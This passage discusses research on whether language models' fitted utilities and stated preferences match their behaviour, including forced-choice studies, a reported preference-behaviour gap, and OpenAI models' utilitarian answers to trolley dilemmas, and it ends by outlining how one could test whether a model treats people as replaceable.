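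Choosing consistently between two options is also different from acting on a preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back, but the researchers reported a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

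Some models do give utilitarian answers to familiar dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that four OpenAI models almost always chose to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several, once the researcher removed misleading features from an earlier study's prompt. But everyone in the trolley and vaccine dilemmas already exists, so these answers aren't evidence about replacement. To find out whether a model treats people as replaceable, researchers would have to ask it to choose between sparing someone and creating a happier being in their place, and see whether it acted on its answer.
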